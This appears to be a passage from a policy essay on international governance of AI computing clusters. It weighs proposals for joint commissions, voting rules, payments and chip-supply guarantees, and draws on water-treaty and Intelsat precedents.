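The best-known proposal is for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) describe a body that would track chips, verify how developers use them, and spread the benefits of AI. They doubt that governments have enough time to create it. Seven years passed between the first American plan for international control of nuclear material in 1946 and the speech by President Eisenhower that started serious talks. Negotiating the IAEA's statute took three more years, and bringing it into force took another year. They also ask who would do the verifying and how the verifiers would keep companies' information secure.

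*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving the supervision of companies to national regulators to try to avoid the second problem. An international organisation would certify that a state regulates civilian AI properly. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips. International bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime already use parts of this method. A state with too few experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

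Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would agree on a structure within six months of a global summit, but more than three years after their report no such organisation exists. The plan would also protect D only partly. A certificate would show that H supervises its developers, but it wouldn't show that H will keep serving D's hospitals. D's market is probably too small for an import ban to worry H, so the threat would depend on larger economies joining the ban.

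The most concrete plan for joint ownership is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States and eight allies would found a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Members would need permission to train frontier models outside the project. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and decrypting a model would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, if engineers can make such a system work. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project.

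The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The note's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but its draft treaty omits this. The other founders would have 15% of the votes between them, and later members could buy up to 23%. If governments bought all of that 23%, they and the United States would together hold 75%. Under the draft treaty, they could then make major decisions even if all the other founders voted against them, along with the 10% reserved for states in good standing.

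Forethought calls the note a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The arrangement it proposes would suit D badly even with better voting rules. Giving nine governments a kill switch protects the founders from the host, but if any one of them could use it alone, nine governments could cut off D's hospitals instead of one.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies with universal reach, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can inspect a cluster or give orders to its operator. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes that the panel review the threshold in a narrow treaty on extreme risks. He also proposes regional computing centres modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, because he expects most states to reject limits on AI unless they gain access to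 it.

LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland that opened in 2022, is a small example of a jointly funded facility. The EU paid about half the cost, and a group of countries led by Finland paid the rest. Each country in the group receives computing time in proportion to its contribution. LUMI has roughly 12,000 AI chips of an older type and mainly serves researchers, so it is a precedent for dividing capacity but not for running a frontier cluster.

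An attack on a shared site could also harm all the states that rely on it. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. The justification was that the centres supported one side's military operations. If H, S and D bought chips together, they should keep military work off them and divide them between two sites.

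### Who can block a decision

A commission with a small jointly owned reserve is more realistic for H, S and D than joint ownership of the whole cluster. H's operator already owns the cluster and has little reason to sell, and D needs only 2% of it. The commission's voting rule becomes the hardest part to negotiate.

Suppose H and S want to raise the training threshold in Article 1 from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. D objects because a 90-day run on the whole of H's cluster, about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would no longer require notice. Users in H take 60% of the cluster's capacity, users in S 30% and users in D 10%. The parties could weight votes by use, as Intelsat did, and require a two-thirds majority. Or they could apply Article 2(3), which gives each party one vote and requires a two-thirds majority that includes at least one host and one affected state.

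| In favour | Votes tied to use | Votes tied to use, with a 40% cap | One vote each, with a host and an affected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and S | 90%: passes | 80%: passes | Fails |
| H and D | 70%: passes | 60%: fails | Passes |
| S and D | 40%: fails | 60%: fails | Fails |

If votes follow use, H and S can raise the threshold over D's objection. Intelsat's cap leaves D with no influence, although it looks fairer because it moves H's excess votes to the others and doubles D's share to 20%. H and S can pass anything together, and neither can pass anything with only D's support. Without the cap, D could help H outvote S. Intelsat's other safeguard, a decision by all governors except three, makes no sense in a body of three.

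Under Article 2(3), D and H can each block the change, but S can be outvoted. S may accept this for thresholds, since its control of chips gives it influence outside the commission. It will probably insist on a veto over anything that adds to its duties. Article 2(6) already gives it one over the list of covered acts.

D would lose its veto if two more affected states joined, because a decision would then need four of the five votes and the other four members could supply them. Protection for D's hospitals therefore has to be an individual right, such as D's veto under Article 2(5) over removing its services from the register.

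The same rule also lets H keep D's hospitals off the register if adding a service needs a vote that includes a host. The technical staff should instead add any service that meets agreed criteria, up to a fixed share of the cluster. H would need that limit because dozens of states could otherwise each register a few per cent.

### Staff, secrets and urgent cases

The commission would need only a small staff. Visiting 20 clusters twice a year with four inspectors, at four days a visit including travel, takes 640 working days, or about three full-time inspectors. Engineers, analysts and lawyers might bring the total to 25 people. If each cost $250,000 a year, the staff would cost $6.25 million a year. If the 20 clusters had 100,000 chips each, an annual fee of about $3 per chip would cover this, which is less than the price of renting a chip for two hours. The treaty should fix the fee for several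 years so that a government cannot punish an unwelcome finding by cutting the budget.

The staff would see secrets that the commissioners do not need to see. Raw data could stay at a secure site in H, where the staff would examine it and send the commission a finding, such as whether a run exceeded the threshold. Few people should have access to a whole model or a complete set of logs, since Khan did not need a senior post to steal secrets. Former inspectors should also have to wait before working for a developer.

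In an urgent case, the head of the technical staff should be able to act before the commissioners meet, as Article 2(4) already allows for thresholds. Under a similar power, the head could order an operator to preserve its logs, suspend one job or restore a registered service for up to 72 hours. The commissioners could then extend the order briefly without H's vote, because H might otherwise protect its operator by refusing. H will accept this only if the order is short and cannot reverse an emergency measure that H took under Article 5(3).

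The articles below are illustrative and combine features of all four precedents. No state has tried them together.

> Article 8: The joint commission
>
> 1. Each Party shall appoint one commissioner, who has one vote. The commissioners shall choose a non-voting chair from a State outside this Treaty.
>
> 2. The commission shall decide:
>
> (a) unanimously, on admitting a new Party, buying a shared facility or releasing confidential data;
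>
> (b) by a simple majority, on procedure and findings of fact, though any commissioner may publish a separate report;
>
> (c) by a two-thirds majority that includes at least one host Party and one affected Party, on all other matters, unless this Treaty provides otherwise.
>
> 3. The technical staff shall enter in the register every essential service that meets the criteria in the annex, until registered services use [10]% of a cluster's capacity. Further entries require the host Party's consent.
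>
> Article 9: Technical staff
>
> 1. The staff shall take instructions only from the commission. Nationals of any one Party shall make up no more than [a quarter] of the staff.
>
> 2. Raw inspection data shall remain at a secure site in the host Party. The staff shall give the commissioners only its findings and the evidence needed to settle a disputed point.
>
> 3. If delay could cause serious harm in another State, the head of the staff may order an operator to preserve records, suspend a job or restore a registered service for up to [72] hours. The Parties other than the host Party may unanimously extend the order once, by up to [7] days. An order may not reverse a measure under Article 5(3).
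>
> 4. Operators shall pay for the staff through an annual fee for each declared H100-equivalent. The commission shall set the fee for [5] years at a time.

### Deadlock, capture and concentrated power

Giving both H and D a veto makes deadlock likely, and H can benefit from stalling. If the commission cannot agree to lower the training threshold, the old figure remains while better algorithms let developers build more capable models below it. Drafters could instead let the staff's published recommendations on technical figures take effect unless two parties reject them. World Trade Organization members adopted a stronger version of this idea in 1995, when they agreed that a panel's ruling would stand unless every member, including the winner, voted against it. Letting staff recommendations take effect this way would give unelected experts real power over an industry, and H may prefer an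 occasional deadlock.

Capture is a slower danger. Clamen and Macfarlane describe how engineers who wanted to dominate nature came to shape the US-Canadian commission in the mid-twentieth century, while some of its chairmen put national interests first. A compute commission would depend on H's operators for data and on H's and S's companies for experienced staff. Intelsat's dependence was even greater at first, because the American company COMSAT managed the system for the largest user. The permanent agreement ended COMSAT's management contract after six years. H's operator could run the shared reserve under a similar time-limited contract, and the staff's offices should be outside H. Neither measure removes the risk, because most people who understand frontier clusters will have worked for the companies that build them.

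Concentration of power is mainly an objection to joint ownership on the scale that Forethought proposes. The 2026 note concedes that a central project could lead to abuse of power and might innovate less than regulated private companies, but it argues that each member of a coalition of democracies would fear domination by the others and demand checks. That is plausible for the founders, but D would not be one of them. If the project had a monopoly on frontier training, D could have no other source for a new model, unlike Intelsat's customers, who could eventually turn to cables and rival satellites.

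A commenter on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* makes the opposite complaint, that a project with several member states could hardly stop the technology from spreading. Urenco's history supports this concern. More partners make it harder for one government to misuse a model, but they also give more people a chance to steal it. The commission proposed here never holds the models, so it avoids most of this dilemma but could not keep D's hospitals running if H broke the treaty.

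## Giving host and affected states reasons to join

D cannot force H to accept any of the duties in the articles so far, so H has to gain something by signing. Canada has accepted limits on its dams on the Columbia River for more than sixty years in return for American electricity and money. This is a leading example of benefit sharing, which means giving a state money, services or access in exchange for running its facility in a way that helps others.

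### The Columbia River Treaty

The Columbia River rises in British Columbia and flows through Washington and Oregon to the Pacific. Melting snow swells it in early summer, often beyond what turbines can use, and it runs low in winter, when people need electricity for heating. Reservoirs in Canada can hold back the summer water, which reduces floods downstream, and release it later through many American dams. The reservoirs would flood Canadian valleys, while much of the benefit would go to the United States.

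According to Montague, the two governments began talks in the 1940s and took about twenty years to reach a deal, with help from the International Joint Commission. The treaty entered into force in 1964. Under it, Canada built three dams with 15.5 million acre-feet of storage (about 19 billion cubic metres) and agreed to run them according to joint plans.

The Province of B.C.'s *Agreement in Principle* explains the two payments Canada received in return. The first, for power, is known as the Canadian Entitlement. Engineers calculate how much electricity the American dams could generate with and without the Canadian storage, and Canada receives half the difference. If the storage raised the total from 100 units to 110, Canada would get 5. British Columbia sold the first 30 years of its share to American utilities for about US$254 million, which helped pay for its dams. Since those 30 years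 ended, it has received its share as electricity at the border, which it can use or sell.

The second payment was for flood control. Canada kept up to 8.95 million acre-feet of space available for floodwater, and the United States paid US$64.4 million in advance for 60 years of this service.

People living near the reservoirs bore much of the burden. The Arrow Lakes can rise and fall by the height of a nine-storey building, depending on American flood control needs, according to Canadian Geographic's *‘We want to let the salmon know we’re still here’*. But the revenue went to the provincial government. Three First Nations began to receive 5% each of the money from selling the Entitlement only in 2023, under four-year agreements described in Province of B.C.'s *Columbia River Treaty News*. H's government could face similar resentment if it kept D's payments while nearby towns dealt with the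 cluster's demand for power and water.

### The quarrel over the split

American officials came to think they were giving Canada too much. *Columbia River Treaty Review*, a US Congressional Research Service report, states that the American operators recommended "rebalancing" the power provisions and that British Columbia disputed several of their assumptions. An opinion piece in The Spokesman-Review argues that the Pacific Northwest may need up to 30% more electricity within a decade and can no longer accept an unfair split.

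The two countries disagree partly about what to count. The formula measures the power the American dams could generate, not what they actually produce, so the United States can owe Canada electricity for water it spills past the turbines to help young salmon. From the Canadian side, the spill is an American choice, and the formula also leaves out benefits to American irrigation, shipping, recreation and fisheries. Both sides' complaints have some merit. A half share of the calculated gain is easy to state, but it is fair only if the calculation includes the main gains and the sharing also accounts for Canada's costs.

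The formula also depended on both sides continuing to cooperate. The operators were supposed to agree on each year's operating plan six years in advance, and without a plan nobody could calculate the Entitlement. Bankes (2026), in *Continuing Implementation of Revisions to the Columbia River Treaty*, argues that the American operators withheld approval of new plans from 2018 to force down Canada's share. He infers this from the annual reports of the treaty's Permanent Engineering Board, but the Board itself attributed the delays to the negotiations. No plan was in place when the operating year began in August 2024, though the dams kept running much as before.

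In September 2024, the two sides replaced the calculation with a fixed schedule. Canada's share starts at an average of 305 megawatts, enough to run two clusters like H's, and falls to 225 by 2034, where it stays until 2044. In exchange for certainty, British Columbia accepted less electricity at first than it had been receiving. Under the old formula, its share might have fallen to zero by the end of the 2020s, because American demand and other power sources had grown. They also agreed that if they cannot approve a new plan, the last one continues. A compute treaty needs the same default, or D could avoid paying by refusing to approve the figures.

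The JURIST commentary on the Nile presents the Columbia treaty as a model of shared data and joint technical oversight. Bankes is more critical of the treaty's engineering board, whose members often come from the governments and operators they oversee. Year after year, the board reported that required plans were missing but still concluded that the treaty had met its objectives.

### A renegotiation on hold

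In July 2024, after more than six years of formal talks, the governments reached a non-binding agreement in principle on a revised treaty. Canada would reserve 3.6 million acre-feet for flood control, 60% less than before, and the United States would pay it US$37.6 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The original payment of US$64.4 million bought 60 years of the larger reserve. Prices have risen about tenfold since 1964, so that payment would be worth about 17 years of the new ones. Canada could also use up to 5 million acre-feet of its power storage for its own purposes. Once the new treaty took effect, the United States would pay another US$16.6 million a year for irrigation and the other benefits missing from the formula.

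Interim agreements put the power schedule into effect until 2044 and the flood terms for three years. The rest depends on an unfinished treaty. Negotiators were still weeks from completing it when President Biden's term ended, according to Weise. Baumhardt (2025) reported in *US pauses Columbia River water-sharing negotiations with Canada amid Trump threats* that the new administration had suspended the talks by March 2025, and British Columbia's website still described them as paused in July 2026. Trade talks then collapsed in August and President Trump imposed 50% tariffs on a range of Canadian goods, according to CityNews' *Trade negotiator says interim deal possible after U.S. midterms sent clear message* (2026), although the tone has since improved.

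If nobody extends the flood terms before they expire in 2027, the United States will have to empty its own reservoirs further and more often before it can call on Canada for help, and it will then have to pay for Canada's losses. A water law scholar told Philomath News that Canada would win a fight over the river, because being upstream and able to divert the water is better than being downstream with a legal right to it.

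According to Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Trump Administration Pauses Columbia River Treaty Negotiations As It Reviews International Engagements*, some Canadians wanted to cancel the Columbia River Treaty as a bargaining chip against US tariffs, but British Columbia's energy minister, Adrian Dix, pointed out that termination would take ten years. That delay makes the threat of little use in this year's trade dispute.

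### Working out a payment

Suppose a limit on H's cluster costs H 20 and saves D 50, in any unit of money. If they split the saving equally, as the Columbia formula splits the power gain, D pays H 25 and both are better off. If the limit costs H 30, H would lose 5 under the same payment, so it refuses. The limit is still worth having because D's saving exceeds H's cost. With a payment of 40, each would gain 10.

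| Cost to H | Saving to D | Payment | H's net result | D's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 25 | +5 | +25 |
| 30 | 50 | 25 | −5 | +25 |
| 30 | 50 | 40 | +10 | +10 |

Any payment above H's cost and below D's saving makes both better off. To split the net gain equally, D should pay H's cost plus half the difference between D's saving and that cost. This rule is safer than paying half the saving because it still works when H's costs rise.

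For example, the 2,000 chips reserved for D's hospitals would cost about $35 million a year to rent. If D would otherwise expect to lose $100 million a year from interrupted services, half the saving would be $50 million, which H would accept. If a shortage doubled the rent to $70 million, H would want to rent the chips to someone else. Under the safer rule, D would then pay $85 million and still be $15 million better off.

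H has a reason to exaggerate its cost, and D has a reason to understate its saving. H's cost is easier to check because companies rent out similar chips on the open market. D's saving has to be estimated by asking what interruptions would have happened without the treaty, just as the Entitlement is calculated by comparison with a river without Canadian dams. The parties should therefore agree on the method of calculation before they know whom it will favour.

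D should pay H for services that go beyond H's existing duties, such as reserved chips, but not for everything H does. If D paid H to stop people from attacking D's banks, it would be buying protection that H may already owe under the no-harm rule, and other hosts might demand the same. In the Trail Smelter case, Canada paid for the damage the smelter caused, and the United States did not pay the company to emit less smoke.

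Payment is also harder to arrange when a limit helps many states. If H's cost is 30 and ten states each save 5, the limit is worthwhile, but no state would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. A joint fund could collect 4 from each state and pay H 40, if enough of them agreed to contribute.

### When keeping the bargain pays

H might accept D's money and later break its promise. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, gives a simple test of when H would gain by doing so. C is H's gain in each round, perhaps a year, that it keeps the bargain. T is its gain in the round when it breaks the bargain, and P is its result in each round after the bargain collapses. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the next round counts compared with the current one.

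If H always keeps the bargain, it receives C + wC + w²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − w). If it breaks the bargain now, it receives T once and P afterwards, or T + wP/(1 − w). As long as T is greater than both C and P, keeping the bargain is at least as good when:

w ≥ (T − C)/(T − P)

With T = 15, C = 5 and P = 0, the weight must be at least 10/15, or two-thirds. At exactly two-thirds, both choices are worth 15.

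The weight a government gives to future gains depends on its patience and on the chance that the treaty will last another round. If a government valued next year's gains at 90% of this year's but saw only a 70% chance that the treaty would still exist by then, its weight would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is too low for it to keep the bargain.

The timing of D's payments also matters. Suppose D offers an extra 4 per round:

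| When D pays the extra 4 | T | C | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra payment | 15 | 5 | 67% |
| At the start of each round | 19 | 9 | 53% |
| At the end of each round, if H has complied | 15 | 9 | 40% |

A single payment before the first round would leave the required weight at 67%, because H would keep the money whatever it did later. The advance payment for flood control on the Columbia had this weakness, but Canada would also have lost its continuing share of the power if it broke the treaty. H may not trust D to pay after each round, so D could deposit each payment with the joint commission beforehand.

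Inspections help by reducing T. If they expose a breach early enough to cut H's gain from 15 to 7.5, the required weight falls to one-third.

The calculation assumes that a collapse would hurt H, but D is a small customer and would probably suffer more. The stronger penalty may come from H's other customers, who would learn that it breaks its promises. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made this argument in July 2026 when Ontario's premier suggested using energy exports as leverage against American tariffs. The Canadian Press' *Carney pushes back on calls to use energy as leverage* (2026) reports that he called trust perhaps Canada's most valuable commodity and said suppliers should think hard before cutting off customers. He did not rule out other options, so this was not a promise. A host that sells computing to many countries has a similar reason for restraint, but one that uses its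 whole cluster for its own military has much less.

### A belief in a lasting lead

The bargain is hardest to sustain if H expects one breach to put it ahead for good. Suppose H believes that a secret training run would produce a model so far ahead of others that H would still gain 6 in every round after the treaty collapsed. P is then 6 instead of 0, and the required weight is 10/9 (111%), which means H would have to care more about the next round than about this one. Even a perfectly patient H would break the bargain, because it expects to do better without the treaty than with it.

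A smaller expected lead also makes cooperation harder. If P is 3, the required weight is 83%. H's decision depends only on the lead it expects, even if that lead would in fact disappear within a year. Heim's view that a compute advantage grows over time would encourage a breach, while evidence that rivals catch up quickly would discourage it.

D could in theory pay more. Raising C from 5 to 10, with payment in arrears, would lower the required weight to 56% even if P were 6. But no affected state could pay enough to match the value a government might place on military dominance.

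This helps show which promises a treaty can support. H would gain little by cutting off D's hospitals, and the gain would not last, so a modest payment may be enough to prevent it. A ban on frontier training requires H to give up a prize it may consider permanent, so it needs much stronger inspections and penalties. If one treaty contains both promises, a breach of the ban should not end the hospitals' service.

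### Chips in return for security

The United States has been offering other countries chips in return for security commitments. Such offers can win cooperation, but they may also make the recipient more dependent on the supplier, especially if the supplier can change the terms unilaterally.

The clearest offer was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put countries into three groups and limited how much computing power the middle group could buy. A company that met American security standards could be exempted from the national limit. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculated that certification would give one company access to more than six times the amount otherwise authorised for its whole country. A host therefore knew what it had to do and what it would get in return. However, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce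 the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Any company that had spent money on certification would have lost the benefit.

Instead, the administration negotiated directly with governments, and in May 2025 it agreed to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy large numbers of advanced chips. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) reports that Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, could buy 18,000 chips in the first phase. A deal under discussion for the Emirati company G42 would have involved the equivalent of more than a million H100s by 2027, perhaps enough for the world's largest training cluster. The UAE also plans a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to The National. That is 33 times the power of H's cluster.

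A legal briefing on Mondaq describes strict security and reporting requirements in these deals, but the governments have not published the full terms. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended that buyers cut financial ties with American adversaries, protect their data centres to US government standards and stop Chinese customers from training advanced models remotely. They also recommended dividing the chips among several companies so that no single Gulf firm could build a frontier cluster.

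These deals do secure some cooperation. The Gulf states get chips they could not make, and the United States gains influence over how the Gulf states use them. A host with a million working chips also has bargaining power until they need replacing, since the supplier cannot easily take them back. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think the United States benefits from keeping Chinese and other customers dependent on foreign cloud services, so some of the dependence is deliberate. The deals do not directly benefit a state like D, which is not a party to them.

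### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains, in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. The UAE joined soon afterwards. According to VOA, the State Department said it would reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries.

On 15 November 2026, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration. They promised to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on. They also called for coordinated action against economic coercion. China's foreign ministry objected to closed groups and to dividing countries by ideology.

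Members can expect closer ties with the main supplier, and those that produce chips or equipment gain some protection for their own industries. As VOA and The National describe it, however, the declaration includes duties to protect technology but does not guarantee a supply of chips. It warns of hostile actors gaining "undue economic leverage" over the members but leaves open what happens when another member has that leverage. A US promise not to cut off essential services in the other nine countries would do more to reduce their dependence.

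### The November rule on overseas data centres

Membership in Pax Silica gives states little protection from US export controls. One day after the declaration, the US Commerce Department released a rule requiring an American licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Singapore was included even though it had helped to found Pax Silica and had just signed the declaration. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they send monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives American operators in Singapore an advantage over local ones, and gives Singapore a reason to rely even more on American companies.

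The rule also controls whom data centres may serve. Suppliers need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Installed chips can need new authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The department previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

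The restricted countries include Cambodia, Iraq and Lebanon. If D were one of them and a single company used the 2,000 reserved chips to serve all of D's hospitals, the company would be using more than two and a half times the limit, and H could not keep its promise without American permission. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, whereas Article 5 would give 12 months' notice.

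The rule has a legitimate aim, since Chinese companies could otherwise rent chips abroad that they cannot buy. Officials will consider licences case by case, and the public can comment until January 2027. But the rule offers hosts little for complying beyond continued access to chips. The Vanguard USA reports that the department may respond with import restrictions if a country tolerates evasion. That threat may make hosts comply, but it also gives them a reason to look for another supplier.

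China is already doing so. In TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says there has been a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own, though it is probably many years behind. Bessent represents one side of the dispute, and low orders could have other causes. Even so, an offer of chips is a weaker incentive once the buyer decides that relying on them is too risky. This gives S a reason to accept limits on its own power, since a supplier that promises not to cut customers off without notice may keep them for longer.

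### Sharing the benefits of AI

Proposals for AI agreements often offer states wider access in return for accepting limits. Stauffacher's regional computing centres and the agency that Bernabei and colleagues describe would both do this. Voting rights can be a further incentive. The best-known precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

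Technology is hard to take back if the recipient misuses it. India, which never joined that treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A copied AI model would be even harder to recover. Renting D a service is safer for H and S because they can stop it, but their ability to do so would also keep D dependent on them.

Money avoids part of the problem. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal by researchers at Oxford, would have AI companies promise to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits. Companies might agree more easily before they know which of them will earn such profits. D could use its share to build a small cluster or pay a second operator. But the money would give D and others a reason to comply with an agreement only if receiving it depended on their compliance.

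An incentive can enforce a treaty only if someone can withdraw it, but a state that relies on the incentive then depends on whoever can withdraw it. Drafters can reduce this dependence by specifying who may withdraw the incentive and on what grounds. If S may stop supplying chips only after a finding by the joint commission, H has a reason to comply and some protection against a change of policy in S.

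### Model wording

These illustrative articles continue the draft. No state has tried them, and the figures in square brackets are for negotiation.

> Article 10: Payments
>
> 1. A Party that depends on a registered service shall pay the host Party the cost of the reserved capacity and [half] of the remaining saving, calculated by the method in the annex.
>
> 2. The paying Party shall deposit each payment with the joint commission in advance. The technical staff shall release the money every [3] months, after confirming that the host Party has provided the service.
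>
> 3. The commission shall update the amount each year. If it cannot agree, the previous amount continues to apply, adjusted for the market price of renting chips.
>
> 4. No Party owes payment for preventing harm that another Party already has a duty to prevent.
>
> 5. The host Party shall spend at least [15]% of the payments in the communities nearest the cluster.
>
> Article 11: Supply of chips
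>
> 1. Each supplier Party shall license the chips, parts and software that registered services need, as long as the host Party meets the security standards in the annex.
>
> 2. A supplier Party may withhold them only if the commission finds that the host Party has failed to meet those standards, and only after the notice required by Article 5(2).
>
> 3. A supplier Party shall not apply new restrictions to chips that already support a registered service, except under Article 5(3).

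The security standards could include location checks, which would give S something useful in return for its promise. S may still reject paragraph 11(2), because under Article 8 the other two parties could outvote it on whether H had met the standards. If S will promise only to give notice and reasons, D should pay H less for the weaker guarantee.

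## Handling disputes, breaches and withdrawal

Even if H gains from keeping its promises, it will sometimes disagree with D about what they mean, and may decide to break one. The treaty therefore needs a series of escalating steps, starting with a question between engineers and ending, if nothing else works, with suspending part of the treaty. India and Pakistan's 1960 treaty on their shared rivers has such a series. It worked for decades, but it has not brought India back since India stopped applying the treaty in 2025.

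### The Indus Waters Treaty

The World Bank brokered the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides six rivers between India and Pakistan. India has the three eastern rivers, and Pakistan has the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. India may use Pakistan's rivers only in limited ways before they cross the border, for example to run power stations that store little water. These three rivers supply 80% of Pakistan's irrigated agriculture, according to *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (Latif, 2026).

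Under the Indus Waters Treaty, India and Pakistan each appoint a commissioner, and the two commissioners try to settle any question first. If they fail, a neutral expert decides technical matters and a court of arbitration decides legal ones. SCC Online's *Indus Waters Treaty* explains that each country picks two of the court's seven members. The other three are a chair, an engineer and an international lawyer, and the World Bank helps fill these seats if the countries cannot agree. The court does not hear appeals against the expert's decisions.

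The Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan stayed in force through the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999. In 2007, after 21 months, a neutral expert settled a dispute over India's Baglihar dam. In 2013, after 43 months, a court decided another over the Kishenganga power project. India took part in both proceedings.

The ladder's one serious gap is that nobody has clear authority to decide which body hears a case. In 2016, Pakistan asked for a court to examine the designs of Kishenganga and a newer project, Ratle, while India asked for a neutral expert. The World Bank appointed both in 2022, although it warned that parallel cases posed "practical and legal challenges" (Khan, 2026, *The river in between*). India has argued ever since that the court is illegal, and has refused to appear before it.

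### India's decision of April 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any link. The next day, India placed the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" ended its support for cross-border terrorism, according to The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules*. The two countries fought for four days in May.

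The court carried on without India. In June 2025, it held that India's announcement had not ended the court's authority. *Pakistan wins water arbitration against India* (Bhutta, 2025) reports that in August the court ruled that India must "let flow" the western rivers for Pakistan's use, and described its awards as final. In May 2026, the court issued a further award on how much water India's power stations may store, which India called "null and void".

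On 31 August 2026, the court ruled unanimously that the Indus Waters Treaty remains fully in force. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) sets out the reasoning. India and Pakistan can end the treaty only through another treaty, and neither can leave it on grounds of sovereignty. Pakistan did not break the treaty by declining to renegotiate it or by objecting to Indian dams, since the treaty itself provides for objections. The terrorism India alleges, even if it occurred, would not be a material breach of a treaty that deals only with water. Population growth, energy demand and climate change were either foreseeable or did not radically alter India's duties. The court found no armed conflict at the time of the ruling, and held that the treaty would remain in force during one.

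The court also issued an interim order on Ratle, barring India from pouring concrete for the dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after the neutral expert rules on the design. Pakistan had requested the order in March and waited about five months for it. The Indian Express reports that the expert's process stopped after April 2025, but the court expects his decision in July 2027.

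India rejected the ruling and says its decision stands. *Beyond abeyance* (Ali, 2026) describes a treaty that is legally in force but increasingly dysfunctional. Pakistan complains that India no longer shares river data, and the chairman of its Senate said in November that blocking its water would be "an act of war" (Arab News, *Pakistan won’t allow water to be used as ‘instrument of geopolitical pressure’*, 2026). India said on 19 November that its position was unchanged. Pakistan's tone softened slightly on 22 November, when a minister visiting New Delhi offered to discuss the treaty if India formally invited him (Nhân Dân, *Pakistan đề nghị Ấn Độ thảo luận về Hiệp ước nước sông*).

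So far, engineering limits have protected Pakistan more than law has. India can use little more of the western rivers without new reservoirs (Hindustan Times, *17 months after abeyance*, 2026), and Vatsa expects large storage or diversion works to take years (*India-Pakistan Water Row*, 2026). D has no such protection, because H's operator could close the hospitals' accounts in minutes.

### Two breaches on the Danube

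In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. A dam in Hungary would send most of the river down a canal to a power station at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia. A second dam at Nagymaros, more than 100 kilometres downstream in Hungary, would smooth out the surges of water from the first. The two states would share the costs and the electricity equally.

Many Hungarians feared for their drinking water and wetlands, and in May 1989 Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros. It abandoned that dam in October, when the works at Gabčíkovo were already well advanced. Czechoslovakia then designed a substitute that it could build entirely on its own territory, and started construction in November 1991. In May 1992, Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. In October, Czechoslovakia dammed the river and diverted 80% to 90% of the water on that stretch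 into its canal.

In September 1997, the International Court of Justice found both states at fault. Hungary had pleaded necessity, which can excuse a breach if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The judges accepted that the environment was such an interest, but found that the danger was too uncertain and that Hungary had adequate alternatives. They ruled by nine votes to six that Czechoslovakia could build its substitute, but by ten votes to five that it could not operate it.

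Czechoslovakia's best defence was that the diversion was a countermeasure, a breach legally excused because it responds to another state's earlier breach. Hungary had broken the treaty first, and Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work. But the court considered the diversion out of proportion to the injury, because taking control of a shared river deprived Hungary of its equitable share.

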